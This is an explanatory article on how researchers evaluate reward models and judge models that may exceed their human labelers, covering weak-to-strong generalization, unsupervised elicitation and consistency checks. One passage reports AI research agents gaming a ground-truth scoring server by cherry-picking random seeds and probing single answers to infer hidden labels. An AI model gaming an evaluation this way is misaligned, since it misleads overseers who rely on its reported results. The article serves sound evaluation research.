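# Evaluating superhuman reward models without ground truth

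## Reward models and the problem of missing labels

A reward model is a learned model that scores the outputs of another AI system, called the policy, which learns to produce higher-scoring outputs. Developers of language models use reward models in place of human judges because training a chatbot by trial and error often requires judging hundreds of thousands of attempts, and paying people to judge them all would be too expensive. Developers instead collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to score everything else.

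Training a reward model on human labels depends on people who can tell a good output from a bad one, and on some tasks that is no longer safe to assume. A reward model built on a strong language model may be superhuman on such a task, meaning that it gives the correct verdict more often than the people available to label its training data. Checking such a model requires ground truth, which is the correct verdict from a source more reliable than the model, but the usual source, human labels, is less reliable than the model.

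Automatic scoring of text is older than chatbots. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces it to researchers who trained translation and summarization systems to score well on formulas that counted the words a text shared with a human-written reference. The systems learned to raise their scores with text that was not even fluent. Scores based on meaning reduced that problem. Separately, work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began in 2017 with game playing and robotics and had reached text summarization by 2020.

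### Learning from comparisons

People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on one of them, so the standard training data come in pairs. A labeler sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks one. The reward model $r(x,y)$ gives each response a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability that the first response wins:

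$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over all pairs. A pair that the model ranks the labeler's way with a lead of 2 costs about 0.13, and the same lead in the other direction costs about 2.13. The loss contains the labeler's choice and no other information about quality. If the labeler picked the worse response, training pushes the score of the worse response up.

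*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the main uses of reward models. RLHF trains the policy to get higher scores from the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks which one to keep. Developers also use the scores to filter training data. A language model with only a prompt to compare or grade outputs in words can fill the same role, and is usually called a judge model.

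### Evaluation by agreement with labels

The obvious way to test a reward model is to hold back some labeled comparisons and count how often the model agrees with the labeler. RewardBench 2, a public benchmark of this kind, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests that real users typed to chatbots. In five of the domains, each prompt comes with four responses, only one of them correct. The reward model earns a point if it scores the correct response highest, so random guessing would score 25% on average. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring some right answers over others.

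Malik and colleagues needed to know which responses were correct, and they found out differently in each domain:

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judge each response separately, and a label counts only if they agree; spot checks by hand |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u; manual check that obeying it did not spoil the answer |
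| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies rubrics (written grading criteria), then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt count as wrong by construction |
| Ties | 102 | Questions and answers written by hand with AI help, then checked |

The best reward model tested averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety and 66.3% on precise instructions. Even with these labels, accuracy was an incomplete guide, because a high-scoring reward model could still train a poor policy if the two came from different model families.

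The sources in the table differ in how well they work as reward models improve. A program that checks for the letter u is as reliable for evaluating a superhuman reward model as a bad one. The factuality labels are less dependable because if both judges miss an error that the reward model catches, the reward model loses a point unless a spot check happens to include that item.

### What agreement measures above the labelers' level

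Suppose labelers choose between two responses and pick the better one 75% of the time. A reward model picks the better one 90% of the time, and its mistakes fall independently of theirs. On a two-way choice the verdicts match when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

The reward model agrees with the labelers 70% of the time, while a model that has learned to copy them, mistakes included, agrees 100% of the time. A developer who picks the reward model with the highest agreement will therefore pick the one that copies the labelers' mistakes.

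| Reward model | Correct verdicts | Agreement with labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 75% |
| Superhuman, independent errors | 90% | 70% |
| No better than the labelers, repeats half of their mistakes | 75% | 75% |
| Copy of the labelers | 75% | 100% |

The model in the third row repeats the labelers' mistake on 12.5% of all cases and makes its own mistakes on another 12.5%, where the labelers were right. It agrees with the labelers on the 62.5% of cases where both are right and the 12.5% where both make the same mistake, so it scores 75%, the same as a perfect model.

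An evaluator can calculate a reward model's accuracy $q$ from its agreement $a$ with the labelers if the labelers' accuracy $p$ is known and the errors are independent. In that case $a = (1-p) + (2p-1)q$, and solving for $q$ with $a = 0.70$ gives the 90%. But it is strange to assume independence for a model that learned from these labelers or from people like them. Examining the disagreements does not settle the model's accuracy either. They make up 30% of cases, and the reward model is right in three quarters of them, but if the same people recheck those cases and repeat their verdicts, every disagreement is recorded as the model's error.

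One alternative is to test whether the model agrees with a group of annotators better than one of the group's own members does. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this into a statistical procedure for deciding when a judge model may replace human annotators. It also reports that, in simulations, a model could pass because the annotators were poor and seldom agreed with each other. A pass justifies replacing those annotators with the model, but it gives little information about how often either is right.

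### Expensive, disputed, wrong and unobtainable labels

"No ground truth" covers several situations, and they call for different remedies.

Some labels are missing only because they are expensive. A careful expert could produce the correct verdict, but reading a long chain of reasoning takes hours. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training methods that need less human input, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that the cost of human evaluation grows as reasoning traces lengthen and interactions take more steps. Paying for more labelers per item helps. If labelers are each 75% accurate and err independently, a majority vote of three is 84% accurate, five labelers reach just under 90%, and seven reach 93%. An evaluator who can afford seven votes per item therefore has labels more reliable than the 90% reward model and can use them to check it.

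Other labels are disputed. Gehrmann took a dataset in which people had judged whether a summary's claims were attributable to the source article. Human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, but both did worse against the human labels than an older model trained for the task. The judges apparently relied on similar features of the text. Some disputes remain even when raters read carefully. Whether a chatbot should refuse a borderline request depends on the application and on the policy of the organization that runs it, so a reward model can be right for one company and wrong for another. Collecting more votes measures this kind of disagreement more precisely but doesn't resolve it, and "superhuman" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a standard.

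Labels can also be wrong even when they are consistent. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had five people read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and guess which was the man's. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct on the test items, while pretrained language models can reach about 80% on the same task. If everyone misreads the same cues, adding more votes doesn't make the labels more accurate.

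Finally, there are verdicts that nobody can produce on any realistic budget. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code is safe to run or even does what the user wanted. Yang and colleagues observe that evaluators of tasks near or above expert difficulty may need a model's help just to find errors.

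A mathematical problem can be very difficult and still have ground truth. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking a proof this way requires far less mathematical understanding than finding it, and the result is as reliable for a theorem that no human could have proved as for an easy lemma. A reward model that predicts whether a formal proof will pass can therefore be tested against the checker's result, however superhuman the model becomes. Yang and colleagues group formal acceptance with the results of running code and the outcomes of games. The guarantee covers only the statement in the formal language. It still takes judgment to decide whether that statement is the intended theorem and whether it is worth proving.

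### How a model can exceed its labelers

A reward model trained on labels that are 75% correct can be right 90% of the time, partly because minimizing the loss averages out random labeling errors. Suppose two groups of labelers are each right on 75% of verdicts. In the first group, every labeler errs at random, so about three in four pick the better response on any given pair. The scores that best fit these labels put the better response ahead by $\log 3$, about 1.1. With enough data and a model able to represent the difference in quality, the fitted reward model ranks every pair correctly. In the second group, the labelers always agree, and on a quarter of the pairs they all pick a response that is longer and worse. The best-fitting scores reproduce that mistake, so the reward model stays at 75%.

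Burns and colleagues built both cases with simple classifiers on science questions. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor when it could exactly simulate the supervisor's mistakes. When they replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

The rest of the explanation lies in pretraining. A language model that can write complicated code has presumably already learned a good deal about what makes code correct. Labels then only have to indicate which concept the model should apply, and flawed labels may be enough for that. Theorists have since proposed conditions under which a student model doesn't learn its supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity in the student, heavier or different regularization (penalties that keep a model from fitting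 its data too closely), and stopping training before the student has absorbed the errors. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) adds differences in how student and teacher represent the data. These conditions describe when the effect can happen, but directly checking whether it has happened for a particular reward model requires the missing labels.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

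Researchers work around missing labels by choosing a task for which they do have the correct labels, hiding those labels during training, and using them only for the final score. The supervisor has to be a person or system less capable than the model being trained. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a small language model in place of a human supervisor.

Their procedure has three steps. They train a small model on correct labels and let it label new examples. They train a large pretrained model, the student, on those flawed labels. Then they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

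$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor's accuracy is 75%, the ceiling is 95% and the student's accuracy is 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is $15/20 = 0.75$. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor. Measuring all three accuracies requires correct test labels, so nobody can compute a PGR for a reward model that is actually superhuman.

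The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in computing power. On 22 language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at roughly GPT-2's level typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the weak label, raised this to nearly 80%.

Students did much worse at reward modeling. On the comparison data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when student and supervisor were fairly close in size. In the example above, a student with a PGR of 0.10 would score 77%. Passing the labels up through a chain of intermediate models, which had helped with chess puzzles, did not help here.

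A preliminary step of generative finetuning did help. The student first learned to predict the text of the prompts and responses, with no information about which response people preferred, before training on the weak labels. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points of PGR, measured against a ceiling model that had gone through the same step. When the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, PGR reached 30 to 40%, but they called this cheating because finding that moment required the correct labels. The finetuning may also have leaked a little supervision, since some of the responses came from humans or stronger models.

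The experiments also showed that students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-modeling task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some errors. Larger students repeated fewer errors, which is encouraging, but this trend may not hold for human supervisors. Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, very little of which consists of small models' mistakes, so a human labeler's errors could be much easier to reproduce. A model that reports what its evaluators would believe is called a human simulator.

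To see how bad that could get, Burns and colleagues made the weak supervisor trivial to imitate. They added a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 ± 0.003 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108 with it. This is an extreme case, because a real labeler's answer doesn't appear in the prompt, but it shows that the gains in the main experiments depended on the students imitating their supervisors poorly.

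### Weak-to-strong reward modeling since 2025

Those numbers are three years old, and the best results are now far higher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used chat preference data with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working as research agents, which reached 0.97 within five days at a cost of about $18,000.

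It is unclear how much of that would hold without ground truth. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels, and they received a PGR score each time. The researchers acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents ran many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others changed a single answer and inferred the correct label from the change in score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an account of the same study, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. But even without these exploits, the search relied on ground-truth feedback over 800 agent-hours.

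The transfer tests are more informative for that reason. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two datasets the agents had not used in the search. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. At production scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student, Wen and colleagues tried a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models. It improved results by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. They suspect their simple way of reading out the large model's preferences was the cause, and they tried only one idea, so this is weak evidence against the approach, but the 0.97 has been shown only for two small models.

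A reward model can have a high PGR and still work on only one dataset. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter students under supervisors of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then tested them on comparisons from other datasets with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness. A Llama student trained on one such dataset, UltraFeedback, beat its supervisor by 1.7 points there but by only 0.6 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Averaged over all settings, plain weak-to-strong students fell 1 point short of the strong ceiling on the dataset they were trained on and 6.4 points short on others. The researchers calculate that weak supervision accounts for only 1.15 of those 6.4 points, and most of the rest appears even when the training labels are correct. Penalizing the student for drifting away from its pretrained internal representations improved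 transfer in most settings.

The same experiments show that PGR can be unreliable. Le and colleagues report some values above 1,000% and others below −1,000%. The formula divides by the difference between the supervisor's performance and the ceiling. In one Qwen experiment, a gain of 0.45 points produced a PGR of 173%, which implies a difference of about a quarter of a point, small enough to make the ratio mostly noise. Comparisons with the 10% figure from 2023 are unreliable for this reason, and also because the Llama students here started from instruction-tuned versions already trained on preferences.

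Another line of work tries to discard the bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor on the supervisor's internal states to estimate which of its labels are correct, then trains the student on the trusted ones. Wen and colleagues (2025) dropped the supervisor altogether. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another, subject to a simple consistency rule. On a public set of chatbot comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on such labels was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% after training on human labels. Accuracy was measured against the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. On the blog-post task, the method reached 80% without being given any labels, matching training on correct labels and beating the humans' 60%.

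They also trained a reward model for a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant this way, using 5,000 comparisons. On average, the resulting assistant scored as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. These scores came from another reward model, the production one for Claude 4 Opus, so they would not reveal any blind spot it shares with the two assistants.

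The method fails when the concept that matters is not prominent in the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues showed that it did no better than chance on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for less artificial failures in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested methods that train without labels or only with labels for easier tasks. Some of their datasets had a feature more conspicuous than truth, such as the political leaning of a statement, and most methods found that feature even though the prompt asked for factual correctness. Other datasets had almost no incorrect examples, or included questions with no definite answer. No technique performed reliably on any of the three problems. The researchers could see the failures because they had correct labels for a test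 set. They point out that such labels would not exist for tasks beyond human ability.

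## Consistency checks and what a contradiction proves

An evaluator without correct labels can still compare a model's verdicts with each other. Suppose a judge model prefers answer A to answer B, but prefers B to A when the two answers appear in the opposite order. If one answer is better, one of those verdicts must be wrong, and the evaluator can see this without knowing the subject. A consistency check tests whether several of a model's verdicts can all be true, without requiring the evaluator to know which of them are.

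Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define a check through two conditions that people can verify, a condition $P$ on the inputs and a condition $Q$ on the outputs. The pair makes a valid check if

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \implies Q(y_1,\dots,y_n),$$

where $y_i$ is the unknown correct output for input $x_i$. In the swap example, $P$ holds when two prompts contain the same answers in opposite orders, and $Q$ holds when the same answer wins both times. A model $f$ violates the check if $P$ holds for some inputs but $Q$ fails for the outputs $f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)$. If all of those outputs were correct, $Q$ would hold, so at least one of them is wrong. The argument doesn't reveal which one. It also makes no assumption about how capable the model is, so it applies to a superhuman model as well as a weak one.

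Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that hold without exception, so that every violation would be a real error. Such rules miss many errors, so a model that passes all of them can still be wrong.

### Kinds of check

| Kind | What the evaluator does | What correct verdicts must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | Shows the same two answers in both orders | The same answer wins |
| Transitivity | Compares A with B, B with C, and A with C | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C |
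| Paraphrase and symmetry | Rewords an answer without changing its meaning, or mirrors a chess position | The verdict or score stays the same |
| Negation and probability | Asks how likely an event is, and how likely it is not to happen | The two probabilities sum to 1 |
| Whole against parts | Asks for an overall verdict and for a verdict on each criterion | An answer that is better on every criterion is better overall |

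A consistency check assumes that the change it makes doesn't affect which answer is better. That is safe when a program swaps the order of two answers, but a paraphrase may change more than the wording. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested typed decision models, most of which are language models altered to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When an AI rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone has no bearing on whether an answer is correct, but both original answers were correct, and the better one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. The rewriting may have made it less so, in which case some of the changed verdicts were right.

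It is also hard to tell whether a model's overall verdict contradicts its verdicts on separate criteria. Lukassen and colleagues asked each typed decision model for an overall verdict, then asked it about six criteria separately and averaged the results. The two methods disagreed on between 1% and 9% of pairs, depending on the model. Those disagreements aren't contradictions, because the six criteria need not count equally. A model would contradict itself if it rated A above B on every criterion but preferred B overall, provided that the criteria cover everything that matters.

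### From contradictions to error rates

A contradiction also puts a lower limit on how wrong the model is. Take a model that gives a claim a probability of $a$ and its negation a probability of $b$, with $a + b = 1.2$. The correct probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$ for some unknown $p$, so the two errors add up to

$$(a - p) + \big(b - (1-p)\big) = a + b - 1 = 0.2.$$

If both errors were smaller than 0.1, they could not add up to 0.2, so at least one probability is off by 0.1 or more. It may be off by much more. If the model gives 0.6 to both the claim and its negation, and the correct probability of the claim is 0.05, the errors are 0.55 and −0.35, which also sum to 0.2.

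For swapped orders, suppose that one answer in each pair is better and that a judge model reverses its choice on a share $f$ of pairs. A reversed pair contains exactly one wrong verdict out of two. On the other pairs, the judge is either right both times or wrong both times. If $w$ is the share of those pairs on which it is wrong, its error rate over all verdicts is

$$e = \frac{f}{2} + (1-f)\,w.$$

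The swap test measures $f$ but doesn't constrain $w$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If a judge reverses 20% of its choices, the test alone shows only that its error rate is between 10% and 90%. The lower bound also holds only if both orders count equally. A judge that always picks the first answer is wrong half the time across both orders, but it would get a perfect score on a benchmark that always listed the better answer first. Lukassen and colleagues found this ordering in their source data and shuffled the answers before testing.

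Transitivity needs a little more counting. Suppose a judge compares every pair among $n$ answers, there is a correct ranking, and $E$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ verdicts contradict it. A triple is cyclic if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and every cyclic triple contains at least one wrong verdict. Each pair belongs to $n-2$ triples, so $E$ wrong verdicts can account for at most $E(n-2)$ cyclic ones. If a share $c$ of all the triples is cyclic, then

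$$c \cdot \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} \le E(n-2), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{E}{n(n-1)/2} \ge \frac{c}{3}.$$

This bound is weak. A judge that flips a coin for each pair produces a cycle in two of the eight outcomes for a triple, or 25%. The bound then shows only that the error rate is at least 8.3%, although the judge is wrong half the time.

Where correct labels exist, it is possible to see how much the bounds miss. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how often judge models reversed their choices on JudgeBench, a benchmark with labels for objective correctness. They also measured agreement with those labels in a separate run. Halving the reversal rates gives the following comparison for the three judges whose consistency fell most when they moved from an easier benchmark to this one:

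| Judge model | Reversed after a swap | Error rate this proves | Error rate against labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.0% | at least 19.0% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3% | at least 12.7% | 33.6% |
| GLM-5 | 22.7% | at least 11.4% | 19.6% |

The bounds hold, but they reveal only about 40% to 60% of the errors. They also do not reliably show which judge is better, since GPT-4o-mini reversed its verdicts much more often than Llama 3.3 70B but made about as many errors.

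### What if there is no correct ranking?

The swap bound assumes only that one answer in each pair is better. The cycle bound also assumes that a single ranking agrees with every correct verdict, which may not be true.

Correct verdicts about factual accuracy cannot form a cycle, because they rank every correct answer above every incorrect one. Majority preferences can. Suppose one labeler ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each labeler's ranking is transitive, but the majority preference is cyclic, a pattern Condorcet described in 1785. If a developer defines the correct verdict as what most people prefer, a judge that reports all three majorities makes no errors, so the $c/3$ bound fails.

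Ties cause a smaller problem. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, point out that cycles arise naturally among options of nearly equal quality. If three answers are exactly equal and the judge must choose, it can produce a cycle without ever preferring a worse answer. If they differ slightly, the cycle contains an error, but a minor one.

The objection holds in these cases, so the cycles can't be counted as errors, but they still cause practical problems. A developer who uses a judge to pick the best of several answers needs one winner, and a cycle makes the winner depend on the order of the comparisons. A developer who trains a policy needs to score some outputs higher than others, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. It therefore makes sense to choose the standard before running the check. A cycle proves an error if the standard is correctness, but if the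 standard is majority taste, it shows only that the judge's preferences don't fit a single ranking.

### Chess, forecasts and court cases

Fluri and colleagues wanted to test their method on a superhuman model, which in 2023 mostly meant a game-playing program. They chose Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that evaluates a position on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). People can tell who won a game. Even strong players cannot say whether the engine's evaluation of a difficult position is right, but a beginner can see that two positions are equivalent.

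The researchers used four equivalences. A position without pawns or castling rights keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. Any position keeps its value if White and Black trade places. Playing a forced move, the only legal one, cannot change the value. And if the engine's recommended move is the best one, playing it should leave the evaluation about the same. The table shows the share of positions where two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

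| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 19.1% | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.7% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 7.1% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Trading places | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. Rotating one board changed White's estimated chance of winning from 1% to 71%, so at least one of the estimates was off by 35 percentage points or more. In a position from a master-level game, the engine recommended a blunder that allowed checkmate, and playing it cut Black's estimated chance of winning from 68% to zero.

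Quadrupling the engine's search only halved the number of consistency failures. Deliberately looking for failures made a bigger difference. At the stronger search setting, the engine's evaluations of a board and its rotation differed by more than 0.5 in 0.01% of randomly sampled cases. An evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly modified the most inconsistent positions raised this rate to 0.4%. Contradictions found this way prove that errors exist, but they are weak evidence of how common errors are in ordinary play, because the error bounds above apply only to the kind of inputs that were sampled.

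In forecasting, the correct answers don't exist yet. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for predictions and counted a violation as strong when it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For negation, a violation is strong if the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of the negation pairs and 12.5% of the paraphrased questions. On 16.0% of the questions about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-meter world record, its forecasts for successive years clearly went the wrong way. It strongly violated Bayes' rule, which connects the probability of A given B with that of B given A, in 58.8% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four checks, but only slightly worse on Bayes' rule (68.6%). Repeating identical questions showed that randomness explained less than a fifth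 of the strong paraphrase violations.

In the legal experiments, people may never agree on the correct answer, only on how some answers should relate. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether to grant bail, then made each record better or worse and asked again. In about 5% of cases, the model denied a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record. People who think bail decisions are usually too strict and people who think they are too lenient can both recognize this as a mistake.

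They also tested an older model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. As in chess, the number of inconsistencies found depended heavily on how hard the testers searched.

### Measuring inconsistency with bets

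A simple difference between probabilities is a crude measure of inconsistency. If a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the total is off by 10 points. If it gives 89% and 1%, the total is also off by 10 points, but the inconsistency is more serious because the forecaster has nearly ruled out something that its other forecast puts at 11%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it without knowing anything about the future.

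They treat each probability as a price in a simulated market. A trader may move a price from $q$ to $p$, and earns $\log(p/q)$ if the event happens and $\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ if it doesn't. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, and the trader moves both prices to 0.5. Whichever happens, one of the two claims is true and the other is false, so the trader earns

$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.6} + \log\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx -0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041.$$

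The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee in this way. For a claim with probability $a$ whose negation has probability $b$, it works out to

$$V(a,b) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.21 also sum to 1.2, but the guaranteed profit is 0.145, more than three times as high. The metric gives more weight to contradictions near certainty, where a wrong forecast is penalized more heavily. It also puts different checks on the same scale, so an evaluator can add up their results. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at a profit of 0.01, roughly what probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 yield.

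The researchers used ten checks, including negation, paraphrase and several rules for "and", "or" and conditional probability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the negation and paraphrase checks. The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes had become known after the models' training. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Violations of the rule $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ predicted the Brier score best, with correlations across forecasters of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. Negation was an unreliable predictor, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets. The arbitrage metric averaged over all ten checks had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49.

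These correlations come from a small group of language models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations make consistency useful for comparing forecasters, but they don't show that making a forecaster more consistent will make it more accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50%, for example, passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini more consistent by asking it several related questions, calculating the prices at which a trader could no longer profit, and using those prices as the new forecasts. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

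### Judge models under the swap test

Early judge models were very sensitive to order, and the newest ones are much less so. Lukassen and colleagues compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They first sent each judge the same prompt twice to measure how often its verdict changed by chance, then subtracted that rate from the rate of changes after swapping the order. After this correction, order changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two 2024 judges, and at most 6% for the 2026 judges.

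The subtraction is right for measuring a preference for one position but wrong for counting errors, because a verdict that changes at random is as contradictory as one that changes with the order. On the set of real user questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when it received an identical prompt. That alone proves an error rate of more than 4% on the pairs where one answer is better. High repeatability can also mislead, because a judge that always picks the first answer is extremely repeatable. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time but had the strongest position preference of their 21 judges.

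Sensitivity to order reappeared in all eight typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, with up to 24 of every 100 verdicts changing beyond what chance would explain. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes this bias completely, because each answer then appears once in each position. Averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points, so a model can score perfectly on the swap test with almost no improvement in judgment.

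*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test suite that combines the swap test with transitivity. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. SAGE measures the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a valid ranking, with ties allowed.

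That second number is a lower bound on errors, since the correct verdicts do form a ranking if there is one at all. Dividing it by 30 gives an error rate to set beside the one from the swap test:

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy | Inconsistent pairs, hard | Error rate proved by swaps, hard | Error rate proved by ranking, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 13.6% |
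| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 21.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 28.7% | 29.6% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% | 16.6% | 21.7% |

Feng and colleagues say that the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Their results support this for Gemini, but the GPT-5 version they tested was inconsistent on 44% of hard pairs. Swapping the order of a pair accounted for almost all the AI judges' proven errors, and requiring a full ranking added at most about one percentage point.

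The human figures come from 20 graduate students judging 50 questions. They aren't directly comparable because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, to prevent anyone from repeating an earlier verdict from memory. So the 33% includes disagreement between people as well as individual inconsistency. Even so, labels from this group would have been an unstable standard for the hard set.

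Part of the inconsistency seems to come from shifting criteria. A judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity, which produces a cycle even if each verdict is reasonable alone. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, inconsistent pairs fell by 16%. Switching between scoring formats caused more inconsistency. On the hard set, GPT-5-Chat's individual scores matched its direct comparisons for only 42% of pairs, and it was the most consistent model on this measure. Some of the mismatches may be ties, which are more likely when a judge has few scores to choose from.

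### Averages that hide bad cases

A judge with a low overall rate of contradictions can still contradict itself on many inputs, and often on some of them. Gupta and Kumar took 30 news articles, each with summaries by eight systems, and had four judge models compare every pair of summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each article's eight summaries form 56 triples. On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of an article's triples were cyclic, depending on the judge and the criterion, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle. On the worst article, Mistral Small 3.1's coherence judgments were cyclic in 30.4% of triples, which is more than coin flips would produce on average.

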